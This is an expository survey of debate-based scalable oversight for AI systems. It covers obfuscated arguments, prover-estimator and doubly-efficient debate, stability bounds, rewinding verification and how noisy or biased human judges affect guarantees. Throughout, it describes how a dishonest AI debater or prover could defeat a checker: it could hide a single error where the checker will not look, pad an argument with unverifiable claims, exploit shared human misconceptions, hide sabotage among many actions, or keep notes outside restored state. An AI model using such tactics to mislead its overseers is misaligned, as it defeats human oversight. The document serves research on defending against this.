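These theorems cover only arguments that a person could have checked by reading a complete transcript, which the debaters have to produce. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters could go much further, exploring small parts of an enormous argument to show that all of it could be trusted. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP in which the check may use random choices and has a small chance of error.

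The transcript may be far longer than the AI system's own reasoning. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a model that has learned an efficient shortcut from its training data. The model answers in a few steps, but a justification that people can follow might be as long as the training data. Under a widely held hypothesis about computation, the human-checkable version is at most polynomially longer, which can still be too long to be practical. If the model takes 1,000 steps and the length of the human-checkable version grows as the fourth power of that number, the human-checkable version has a trillion steps.

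Debaters can save work by expanding only the disputed step of an argument, but only if the challenger can tell which step to dispute. Suppose the model's argument has 10,000 steps and each one expands into 10,000 steps that a person could check. Alice writes the short version, Bob picks one step, and Alice expands only that one, so she writes 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. But this brings back obfuscated arguments. Alice can fill the short version with answers that neither debater can verify, exactly one of which is false. Bob doesn't know which to pick, so he has to expand them all.

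The post proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question she relies on. In the factoring example, he multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether a given interval contains a factor of the product. If she wrongly says no, he reveals the factor. The test needs a question that looks just like the real ones but whose answer Bob already knows, and he cannot always make one. For example, if the question asks for an input that a cryptographic scrambling function turns into a fixed output, creating a solved example is no easier for Bob than solving the original. If the output can be anything, he can make a solved example by choosing an input first and scrambling it.

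Alice might also admit that she cannot answer Bob's test question but insist that she can answer the original one. According to a reply in the comments, this admission would count against her only if the two questions were comparably hard, and the researchers did not know how to formalise comparable difficulty. Their later protocol, prover-estimator debate, instead relies on arguments in which no single part decides the result.

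Bob's computation also matters after training, when no human judges the debates and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. His silence is therefore informative only if he had enough computation to check everything. Suppose a research report has 300 claims and each takes 2,000 steps to derive, so that T is 600,000. If Bob can check only half of the steps and a single error is equally likely to be anywhere, he misses it half the time. If Alice can predict which half he will skip, she can put the error there and he will always miss it. Whenever he misses the error, the user sees an answer without objections, just as they would if the report were sound.

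Another suggestion from the comments is for developers to give one debater more resources, then the other, and see whether the outcome changes. If it does, the original budget was too small for that question. This should work for questions where more thinking gradually produces better answers, such as a search for the best plan. It is less useful for factoring, where Bob has nothing to show until he finds a factor. An unchanged outcome would be weak evidence that the budget was large enough, because even a thousandfold increase might leave him far short of finding one.

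Debate also assumes that one of the two debaters will argue for the truth. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and uses a single untrusted AI system. The judge repeatedly restores the system to a saved state and asks it about different parts of its work, so no answer can depend on the other questions. The method applies only if the result would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the black-box answers changed, and it needs about 1/ε queries. In an experiment with an image classifier as the black box, the judge typically needed about 76 queries for computations that make up to 67 million. The AI system still has to run the entire computation. The method also offers no guarantee if one wrong answer can change the result, whereas in doubly-efficient debate Bob can point to that answer.

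### What the hardness claims rest on

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe obfuscated arguments as ones that a dishonest debater can produce in polynomial time but an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Claims of this kind have different justifications, and one of those justifications failed in 2026.

| Claim | What it rests on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An honest debater can win in about T log T steps | An explicit protocol | Proved |
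| Finding one wrong answer among N black-box answers can take about N queries | A counting argument | Proved |
| Some flaws that are easy to recognise take more than polynomial time to find | P ≠ NP | Open |
| Some of them take exponential time to find | Exponential Time Hypothesis | Hypothesis refuted |
| Nobody can find the false interval for a 2,048-bit number | Hardness of factoring | No published method |

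The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. According to the hypothesis, the worst cases take at least 2^(δn) steps for some fixed δ above zero. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

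The quantified formulas behind the debate theorem include 3-SAT as a special case, so the hypothesis used to imply that finding the winning moves takes exponential time in the worst case. That may still be true, but deriving it now requires a separate assumption about quantified formulas. The debate theorem and the three theorems on doubly-efficient debate don't depend on the hypothesis.

The new algorithms do not make these searches practical. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026) quotes researchers who call them only "slightly subexponential". If the exponent were *n*/log₂ *n* for *n* variables, for example, a search with 1,000 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ steps instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still far too many to run. Such an algorithm would not help with RSA-2048 either. Written as a 3-SAT problem using schoolbook multiplication, the search for its factors has more than a million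 variables, so the exponent would be about 50,000, compared with 117 for the number field sieve.

Other problems may be less safe. Guan and colleagues cite work that uses the refutation to get a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, which encryption also relies on. They take this as a reason not to build oversight methods on unproven cryptographic assumptions.

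Whether P equals NP is unknown. If it does, Bob can find in polynomial time any flaw that the judge could quickly recognise, including a factor of RSA-2048. If P does not equal NP, some of these searches take more than polynomial time, but not necessarily exponential time. A search that takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps is not polynomial, yet at *n* = 100 a computer running a billion steps a second would finish it in about five hours. P ≠ NP also concerns only the worst cases. To mislead a judge, Alice must be able to produce hard cases on demand, which P ≠ NP alone does not guarantee.

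In November 2026 Google Research released papers that prove the running time of the number field sieve, a factoring method, without relying on unproven assumptions, according to BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026). The proof covers only this method, so a faster one could still exist.

The bounds on black-box queries hold however P versus NP is resolved. If one of a million answers is wrong and nothing distinguishes it from the rest, Bob needs about 500,000 queries on average to find it. But the bound holds only while the answers are a black box to him. Human judgments follow patterns, and a model that has learned them may need fewer queries to find the error. A query bound therefore limits what a protocol can guarantee for every possible set of judgments, but a capable debater may do much better on the judgments people actually make.

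## Check how far one hidden error can sink an argument

Bob loses to an obfuscated argument because one false statement is enough to make the conclusion wrong, and he can't find it. If the conclusion would still hold with a few false statements, Alice needs many of them to defend a wrong answer, so Bob has a fair chance of finding one even if he checks statements at random.

### How firmly 99 papers support a claim

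*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a social-science claim that people would accept if most papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them meet this test. A majority is 50, so if the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 papers fail the test. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17/66 chance, about one in four, of picking a bad one. If Alice says that only 50 papers meet the test, one bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and Bob's chance of picking a bad one can be as low as one in 50.

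Stability, written ρ, is the inverse of that chance. It is 66/17, or about 4, in the first case and 50 in the second, so a low ρ means a sturdy argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) defines it for one step of a decomposition. Random errors, in any pattern, are added to the correct answers to the parts, so that each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The step is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion then has at most a probability ρε of being wrong.

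The words "in any pattern" matter because they make the definition cover the worst case. Suppose each of the 66 papers has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least 17 are flawed is about 1 in 5,000. But papers that share a dataset can all fail together, and in the worst case the majority would be wrong 39% of the time.

When a conclusion needs every part to be true, ρ equals the number of parts, so an argument with ten necessary steps has a ρ of 10. Complexity theorists call this quantity fractional block sensitivity and had already used it to study how many queries a checker needs.

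### A debater who only estimates

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to choose which subclaim to attack, which he can't do against an obfuscated argument. In prover-estimator debate, he only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice chooses which subclaim to debate next, and she gains only by showing that Bob's estimate was wrong in the direction she named.

Alice first answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer. Each round then has five steps:

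1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. There are 2^q of them.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and a rule agreed in advance works out whether the claim would then be true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she gains this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she gains the reverse.
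5. Alice picks a subclaim to debate next, and Bob's probability for it carries over.

After d rounds of splitting, a person judges the last claim, and this judgment replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten necessary subclaims, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. His answer implies that the claim is false, which agrees with his earlier estimate, so Alice gains nothing in that round. It also gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. A subclaim that Alice picks blindly will be true nine times in ten, so on average she can't profit by calling Bob's estimate too high or too low. Bob can give this answer only if he can assign probabilities to combinations of subclaims. If he could only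 give ten separate estimates of 90%, and the rule treated them as independent, they would imply a 35% chance that the claim was true.

In the paper's first version, from June 2025, Bob could estimate the probability of each subclaim assuming the earlier ones were true. That version's main theorem had an error in how it handled conditional and overall probabilities. The July 2026 version uses the protocol and definition of stability given here.

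### What an honest Alice can count on

Stability matters when Alice is honest and Bob is not. Suppose ρ = 4, there are three levels of splitting, and the true answer is yes, but Bob gives it a 50% probability. To keep his next estimates consistent with this, he must be wrong about some subclaim by at least 12.5 percentage points, a quarter of his original error. Alice picks that subclaim. His error is at least 3.1 points one level down and at least 1/128, or about 0.8 points, at the last level. A person then gives the correct answer, and Alice gains 1/128. She lost only 1/512 from Bob's first lie in the opening draw, because the stakes were 256 times lower.

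If Alice relied on 50 papers out of 99, Bob could deny a true claim while being wrong by only two percentage points about each paper. He would then lose too little in later rounds to make up for what Alice lost when he denied the claim. The protocol therefore can't reliably reward true answers supported only by fragile arguments.

The theorem has two parts. Completeness covers an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim correctly and whose argument is ρ-stable at every step. If each condition holds for a share 1 − γ of questions, she can earn an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a share 1 − 2γ of them, however much computation Bob uses. Soundness covers any Alice at all, including one with unstable, obfuscated arguments. For each strategy she might adopt, there is a Bob who limits her average reward to

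P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is as small as we like, at the price of a larger Bob. An Alice who is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most about 80% of what she could have earned by always being right.

Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so Alice has to commit first. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge could still get a particular question wrong.

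### The size of the estimator

Bob's size, counted in steps that may each consult a copy of Alice, is at most proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²

for questions of length n. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 when Alice splits each claim in two and about a billion when she splits it into ten. In addition, η has to be well below 1/ρ^(d+1), or Bob's slack would swamp the difference between honest and dishonest play. At depth 3 that margin is 1/256 for ρ = 4 and about one in six million for ρ = 50. Since the formula has η squared, the second case multiplies Bob's size by a further 600 million.

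Stability saves work only if ρ, which can never exceed q, is much smaller than q. The protocol is therefore most attractive for wide splits, but 2^(3q) is enormous for those splits. With nine papers, six of them in favour, ρ is 3 and 2^(3q) is 134 million. With 99 papers, 2^(3q) is about 10⁸⁹. The formula is an upper limit, and a trained model may not need to represent every combination separately. Even so, the proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It builds him with a procedure that consults the correct answers at every step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could run this procedure. Developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds him.

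In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about the first version, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) wrote that their result leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. In the comments, Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, praised the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem. A judge can always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but she thought the difficulty was always to accept the honest arguments that look just like the obfuscated ones. She did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving agreed and hoped for more experiments with human participants.

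Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. A stronger or very different Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob can't counter.

### Letting chance choose the subclaim

In October 2026 Li and colleagues, who include Brown-Cohen, published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob no longer estimates anything. Each round has three steps:

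1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and says which are true. Her answers must imply her answer to the current claim.
2. Bob calculates ρ for those answers. If it exceeds a limit set in advance, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the debate moves to it.

After d rounds a person answers the question that remains, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

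To choose the probabilities, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. Any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and Bob keeps the sum of all the weights as small as he can. That smallest sum is ρ. When 66 of 99 papers are in favour, each of the 66 gets a weight of 1/17. If the claim also requires a particular dataset to be genuine, that subclaim gets a weight of 1 because it can overturn the conclusion alone, and ρ rises to 4.9. Bob then checks the dataset about 20% of the time and each paper about 1.2% of the time.

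If Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, correcting her false answers to the subclaims would change the conclusion. Those false answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies to the false answer he picks, one level down. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least ρ^(−d), even though he never knows which subclaim is false.

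At ρ = 4 and depth 3, this is only one in 64. A dishonest Alice might win 63 debates out of 64, while an honest one wins them all, so the developer has to run the debate many times to tell them apart. The table gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer, and the minimum number of queries any protocol would need at depth 3.

| Each claim rests on | ρ | Runs at depth 1 | Runs at depth 2 | Runs at depth 3 | Lower bound at depth 3 |
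|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 papers in favour out of 99 | about 4 | 11 | 47 | about 190 | 58 |
| Ten necessary steps | 10 | 29 | 299 | about 3,000 | 900 |
| 50 papers in favour out of 99 | 50 | 149 | about 7,500 | about 374,000 | 112,500 |

Each run ends with one human judgment. At a minute each, 190 judgments take about three hours and 374,000 take about 6,200 hours. The full tree at width 99 and depth 3 has 970,299 questions at the bottom, so a stable argument saves nearly all the work of judging them. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment here, but the debaters would have to work through the whole tree.

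Greater depth can cancel the savings. At ρ = 4 and depth 10, 95% detection takes about three million runs. Splitting a million-step procedure in half 20 times gives a ρ of only 2, but 2²⁰ equals 4¹⁰, which is about a million.

The new protocol improves on prover-estimator debate by giving a guarantee for each individual question. It also makes honesty the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. Both protocols still reject a true claim if Alice has only a fragile argument for it. Raising the limit on ρ allows more of these claims to be accepted, but the developer has to do more runs.

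### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d queries to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For 95% accuracy that is 0.9ρ^d, about a third of what their own protocol uses. The bound holds even if the checker sees the whole tree in advance and an honest Bob helps.

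However the checker chooses which of the 66 papers to query, some group of 17 receives at most 17/66 of its queries. If those 17 papers are bad, the claim is false, but each query has only about a one in four chance of revealing it. In a deeper tree, errors can be hidden the same way inside each of the 17, so the chance shrinks by the same factor at every level.

The bound counts queries by Bob and the judge together. Bob could save human time by predicting people's answers, but his predictions count as queries too. The proof also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different and that human judgment is a black box. Li and colleagues conclude that further progress requires dropping the black-box assumption. They doubt that the approach used in earlier theorems about interactive proofs would work here, because it would require reading the "code" of human judgment.

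### Checking a single untrusted system

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that developers can count on one debater to be truthful and on both to be equally capable. They study a single untrusted AI system, the prover, that has to convince a much weaker verifier.

No such method can need little checking for every computation that uses black-box answers. Suppose the result is whether an even number of a million people said yes. A single false answer reverses it, so the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues cite a general impossibility proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025). *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes, citing doubly-efficient debate, that a second prover removes this limit.

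Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when at most a fraction ε of the black-box answers change. In their least demanding protocol for such computations, the prover writes down all the questions and answers and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, so it can't change the list later. It then proves that these answers lead to the claimed result. The verifier asks to see 2/ε randomly chosen entries and checks them against the black box. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance that the checks catch none of them is at most 14%.

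If 66 of 99 papers are in favour, the majority survives any 16 changes, so ε is about 16% and 13 checks are enough. But the verifier has to know in advance that the computation is robust. If only 49 papers actually support the claim, one false answer creates a majority, and 13 checks would miss it 87% of the time. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob tests the sensitivity of Alice's answers, so she would lose if she claimed a bare majority.

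Robustness also gives all answers equal weight. If one of 100 answers can overturn the result, as with the dataset above, ε has to be below 1% and spot checks save nothing. But ρ is still only 4.9, because Bob can check the decisive answer more often than the others.

Chen and colleagues found a second exception, for black boxes that follow a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at few points, so a prover that lies about one answer has to lie almost everywhere, and one query is enough to catch it. But the verifier must be able to query the polynomial at points that don't correspond to any real question. Nobody knows how to extend a person's judgment to such points, although it can be done for a database.

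Guan and colleagues keep the robustness condition but replace the fingerprint with rewinding to a saved state. Their guarantee needs no cryptographic assumptions and holds against a prover with unlimited computation. It fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't also restore, so using it would require cutting an agent off from outside files and the internet.

The method was tested on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each black-box query checks whether a small classifier, shown six pixels of an image, recognises a given digit. The computation takes a majority vote over many such views. About 31% of the answers would have to change to reverse the vote, so the verifier needed only about 76 queries, regardless of the number of views. With 76 queries, the chance of accepting a wrong result is below about one in a trillion. Nine queries would be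 enough to detect a wrong result 95% of the time.

The experiment shows that the protocol runs, but gives little evidence about realistic oversight. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose votes were already robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. The protocol is useful when a computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, and the computations in this experiment did not. The prover took about 60 times as long as running the largest computations directly, although each answer was a table lookup and the overhead would matter less if judgments took longer. Guan and colleagues also did not count the overhead of saving and restoring the system.

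Both methods require the verifier to have a description of the computation. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do about tasks that people don't know how to carry out at all.

### Which real arguments are stable

The same research report can support a stable or an unstable argument, depending on the question. Suppose Alice says that all 300 claims in a report are correct. One false claim makes her wrong, so ρ is 300. Finding that claim with 95% probability would take about 900 random picks, which is more work than checking each claim once. Now suppose the question is whether at least 90% of the claims are correct, and Alice says that 290 are. Her answer to that question is wrong only if at least 21 of those 290 are false, so ρ is about 14 and 40 checks are enough. At two hours per claim, that takes 80 hours, compared with 600 for checking every claim. But the reader must accept that some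 claims may be false, including the most important one.

The same applies in Buhl and colleagues' model of sabotage. If an agent needs 30 bad actions out of 1,000 to ruin a piece of research, the claim that the work is safe has a ρ of about 33, and checking about 100 actions at random will catch a false claim 95% of the time. If one bad action is enough, ρ is 1,000 and sampling is no better than checking everything.

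Mathematical proofs are among the least stable arguments because every step has to hold. Barnes read the first version's definition of stability as ruling them out. The revised definition allows them, with a ρ as large as the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on noisy evidence. This works only if important questions divide neatly between the two, which they describe as an optimistic hope.

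To make an argument sturdier, Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, and taking the majority answer. This redundancy protects against random mistakes, but does less against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a result needs 1,000 correct answers. If each question is asked five times, the prover has to falsify three answers out of 5,000 instead of one out of 1,000. The false share falls from 0.1% to 0.06%, so random checks are less likely to find a false answer.

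If each claim has enough independent evidence, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can turn an unstable argument into a stable one by voting. Their protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, and if it only looks independent, the guarantee against dishonest answers fails as well. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a human judge could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her physics experiments had used the wrong tactics and could have drawn on more independent lines of evidence. She also pointed out that extra evidence makes an argument more stable but less compact. A judge exploring the tree needs to learn quickly which debater is dishonest.

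Jacob Pfau, who also commented on the post, proposed a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide, without seeing it, whether the proof uses a particular other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

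## Check the judge's time and error rate

Once the debaters have narrowed a dispute down, the judge has to settle it. The theorems differ in how much the judge must read to do so, and they make strong assumptions about how reliably people answer.

### Reading 43 bits of a trillion

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much the judge reads by debate query complexity. For a yes-or-no function of *n* input bits, this is the smallest number of bits a judge can read while the honest debater can still always force the right verdict. The judge can read bits from the input or the transcript, choosing each one after seeing the previous ones. The definition does not limit the length of the transcript or the debaters' computation.

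For a circuit with 2⁴⁰ gates, about 1.1 trillion, the bound of log₂(size) + 3 is 43 bits. Forty bits identify the gate that Bob disputes, and the other three give its value and the values of its two inputs. Suppose Alice says that the circuit's output is 0. If it is 0, she can list the true value of every gate, and Bob has no error to point to. If it is 1, any list that ends in 0 must include at least one gate whose value doesn't follow from its listed inputs.

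Alice's list fills 137 gigabytes, and Bob may have to check every gate on it. At a billion gates a second, this takes him about 18 minutes. With 2⁶⁰ gates, the judge would read only 20 more bits, but Bob would need 37 years.

For a shallow circuit, Alice doesn't have to write the list. The debaters can start at the output and work down, taking turns naming the input that supports their side, until they reach a bit of the original question. The judge reads one bit per level plus that last bit. If the 2⁴⁰ gates form a balanced tree with 40 levels, the transcript is 40 bits long and the judge reads 41. If the circuit is a billion levels deep, the judge would read a billion bits, so the written list is better. Either way, the debaters need to know the gates' values to choose their moves.

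The proof also assumes that the judge knows the circuit's wiring. To check a gate, the judge must know its type and which two gates feed it. A list of this information for 2⁴⁰ gates takes about 11 terabytes, although a short rule can replace the list for many circuits.

### Why a few bits are enough for PSPACE

The main theorem is that the problems a judge can decide by reading O(log *n*) bits are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE by allowing polynomial-length advice that can depend on the question's length but not on the question itself.

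One half of the proof applies cross-examination to the judge. The best-play theorem shows that every problem in PSPACE has a debate with a polynomial-time judge, and a polynomial-size circuit can compute that judge's decision. After the original debate, Alice writes out the value of every gate in the judge's circuit, and Bob names a gate whose value is wrong. A new judge checks only that gate. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, the new judge reads 3 log₂ *n* + 3 bits.

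For the other half, suppose a judge reads *a* · log₂ *n* bits, for some fixed *a*. Each bit can send the judge to one of two places next, so there are at most *n*^*a* places where the judge could look. The debaters can skip every round outside those places, which leaves a debate of polynomial length. The advice can contain a polynomial-size table that lists where the judge looks next after each possible answer.

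The same counting shows that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, because the judge must be able to reach all of them. For a million-bit question, that is at least 20 bits, or at least 17 if the judge reads at random and accepts an error rate of up to a third.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit question takes about 20 queries, however hard it is, but their theorem doesn't guarantee so few for every problem. If the original judge's circuit has *n*³ gates, where *n* is the length of the question in bits, the bound is 63 queries, and a larger power of *n* raises it further. Proving that some problem needs more than the minimum is also hard. A proof that a particular problem in NP requires log₂ *n* + 6 queries would show that its circuits need at least 8*n* gates, and the best such lower bound the paper cites is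 about 5*n*.

A developer can't convert these bits directly into human work. In the example with 2⁴⁰ gates, 40 of the 43 bits are the address of a single AND or OR gate, and the other three are its inputs and output. A question that needs human judgment can have a one-bit answer and still take far longer to settle than checking a gate. The paper leaves open how questions about human values would change the count, and whether so few bits are still enough when the debaters have limited computation.

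The reduction to O(log *n*) bits adds only a polynomially long list of gate values to the debaters' work, but it doesn't make the original debate easier to win.

### What a noisy judgment costs

People disagree, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each human judgment as a random draw in their paper on doubly-efficient debate. In their caffeine example, Alice leaves out a study as flawed and must estimate how likely a person is to agree, perhaps 75%. If Bob disputes her estimate, the judge asks human raters and checks it against the share who agree.

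Small errors in these figures can add up. Suppose a procedure has 1,000 questions and outputs yes only if nobody objects to any of them. The output is always yes if the chance of an objection is zero for every question, but only 37% of the time if the chance is 0.1% for each. Alice could therefore change the result by misstating each probability by a tenth of a percentage point, and a panel of a few hundred raters would probably not notice.

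The theorem controls this with a Lipschitz constant, K. A procedure is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most some amount changes the probability of a final yes by less than K times that amount. In the example above, K is at least 632. If 1,000 raters instead vote on a single question, each with a 75% chance of saying yes, K is only about 3.5, because that chance has to fall by roughly 25 percentage points before the result is in doubt.

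Each round of the protocol has three steps:

1. Alice states the probability that the next answer is yes.
2. Alice and Bob each supply a random number, and the two together determine the answer. If either number is truly random, the other debater can't steer the result, so Alice can no longer pick an unlikely run of coin tosses.
3. Bob accepts the step or disputes it. If he disputes it, the debate ends and the judge samples human answers to that one question.

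The judge needs O(K²) queries (Theorem 6.2). The number is quadratic because doubling K doubles the precision required, and estimating a share twice as precisely takes four times as many sampled answers. Alice wins at least 60% of the time if she is honest and at most 40% if she is dishonest.

With the constants printed in the protocol, the judge uses a precision setting *d* = 150K and collects

r = 192 · *d*² · log 100

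answers, where the logarithm is natural. For K = 1, *d* is 150 and *r* is about 19.9 million. The judge rejects Alice's figure if it differs from the sampled share by 1/600 or more, which is a sixth of a percentage point. For the vote among 1,000 raters, a single dispute would take about 244 million judgments, although people could hold the vote itself with 1,000.

Debate saves human work here only if the procedure is longer than the sample. Even at K = 1, people could carry out any procedure with fewer than 20 million judgments with less work than settling one dispute about it would take. For sufficiently long procedures, debate saves work if K grows more slowly than the square root of the number of steps.

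These constants could be much smaller. The proof bounds the sampling error with a loose version of the Chernoff inequality. Hoeffding's inequality, which is equally standard, gives the same certainty with a sixth of the answers, or 3.3 million. Also lowering *d* from 150 to 10 reduces the number to about 15,000, but the proof then guarantees only that Alice wins at least 54% of debates when she is right and at most 49% when she is wrong. A developer would need to run about a thousand such debates to tell the two cases apart with 95% confidence, which could cancel most of this reduction.

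A version of the theorem in Lean uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the Lean proof covers correctness and counts only queries as running time. It therefore supports the theorem but does not confirm the figure of 20 million. Irving (2023) posted the main steps of the code in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*. The program calls the judge only after Bob rejects a step, so a debate without a dispute needs no human judgments.

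The debaters need much more computation than the judge. In the proof, each honest debater estimates every probability by sampling its own predictions of human answers. For K = 1 and 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million predictions per step and 50 billion in all. A language model could state its estimate directly, which would be much cheaper. But the proof needs an honest Alice to be within a twelfth of a percentage point of the true share at every step, and I would be surprised to see

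 a model predict human disagreement that finely.

### When people carry out a check wrongly

Theorem 6.2 defines the correct answer as the share of people who say yes. But some questions have a definite answer that a person can get wrong, for instance by misreading a timetable. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies this case, with a single AI system making a claim and a person checking parts of it.

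Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI system says has no conflicts. The organizer lists everything that must hold, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, then draws requirements at random and asks the system for the relevant records. One failed check rejects the schedule. Two numbers determine how much a passed check is worth:

- *q* is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. With 100 requirements and at least one conflict, *q* is 99%.
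- *c* is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.

A false claim then passes each check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The organizer accepts the schedule once the product of these bounds falls to a target δ or below, so the chance of accepting a bad schedule is at most δ, whatever the AI system does.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that for δ = 5% and *c* = 90%, the organizer needs more than 300 passed checks but has a budget of 20. The exact number is 332. Someone who never makes a mistake would need 299, so human error adds only about a tenth to the number of checks needed to catch a bad schedule.

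The organizer's error rate does much more damage when the schedule is good. The guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is the probability that the person gets every check right and the system answers every question adequately. Even with a perfect system, the chance of getting all 332 checks right is 0.9³³², which is less than one in a trillion. To guarantee that a good schedule passes 80% of the time, the organizer would have to get about 99.93% of checks right. This bound is pessimistic because a good schedule would still pass despite some mistakes, but a rule that rejects after one failure is clearly a poor fit for a reviewer who gets one check in ten wrong. Checking all 100 requirements once would also take only a third of the work.

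With stronger checks, a wider range of review lengths keeps both error rates acceptable. In another of their examples, each check catches at least 80% of false claims when done correctly, and the reviewer's reliability starts at 98.5% and falls slightly each round as they tire. Reviews of two to 11 checks then keep false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. With a single check the reviewer accepts too many false claims, and with 12 or more they mistakenly reject too many true ones.

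Splitting up a review can help for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues compare one full recalculation of a matrix product with five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong product at least half the time. They assume a person gets the full calculation right 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% chance of accepting a wrong product. The five tests reduce that chance to 3.3% and still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. The reliability figures are assumptions, and the study had no human participants.

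### Errors that everyone shares

Adding raters removes errors only if the raters make those errors independently. If each of 11 raters is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 98.8% of the time. If all 11 share a misconception that affects a fifth of the questions, the majority is still wrong on that fifth. When some errors are shared and others are independent, adding raters can't reduce the error rate below the share of questions that everyone gets wrong.

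Zhang and colleagues' bounds do not assume independent errors, but they require *c* to hold for every question that might come up and every way the AI system might present the records. If the organizer always misreads sessions listed in another time zone, *c* is zero for those requirements. The general bound on false acceptance then gives no guarantee, even if the organizer gets 95% of all checks right. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate is not evidence for *c*, since a system could give accurate answers in a form that is hard to check.

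Debate makes shared errors more dangerous because the debaters choose which question the human judges. Suppose a procedure contains a million judgments and people are wrong about 1% of them. A random query would hit an error 1% of the time, but a dishonest Bob who knows where people go wrong can choose to dispute one of those steps. If Alice has given the true answer for that step, the human rules against her, and in a protocol with a single query she loses the debate.

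Alice can protect herself and win by giving the answer that people would give instead of the true one. The debate then returns whatever the full procedure would have returned with the same mistaken people in it. Geoffrey Irving, one of the originators of debate, therefore separates the question of whether the full computation, with every branch followed, is safe under all the relevant errors from the question of whether training for debate produces one of those safe versions. Systematic human bias can make the full computation unsafe, which leaves the protocol with nothing sound to approximate.

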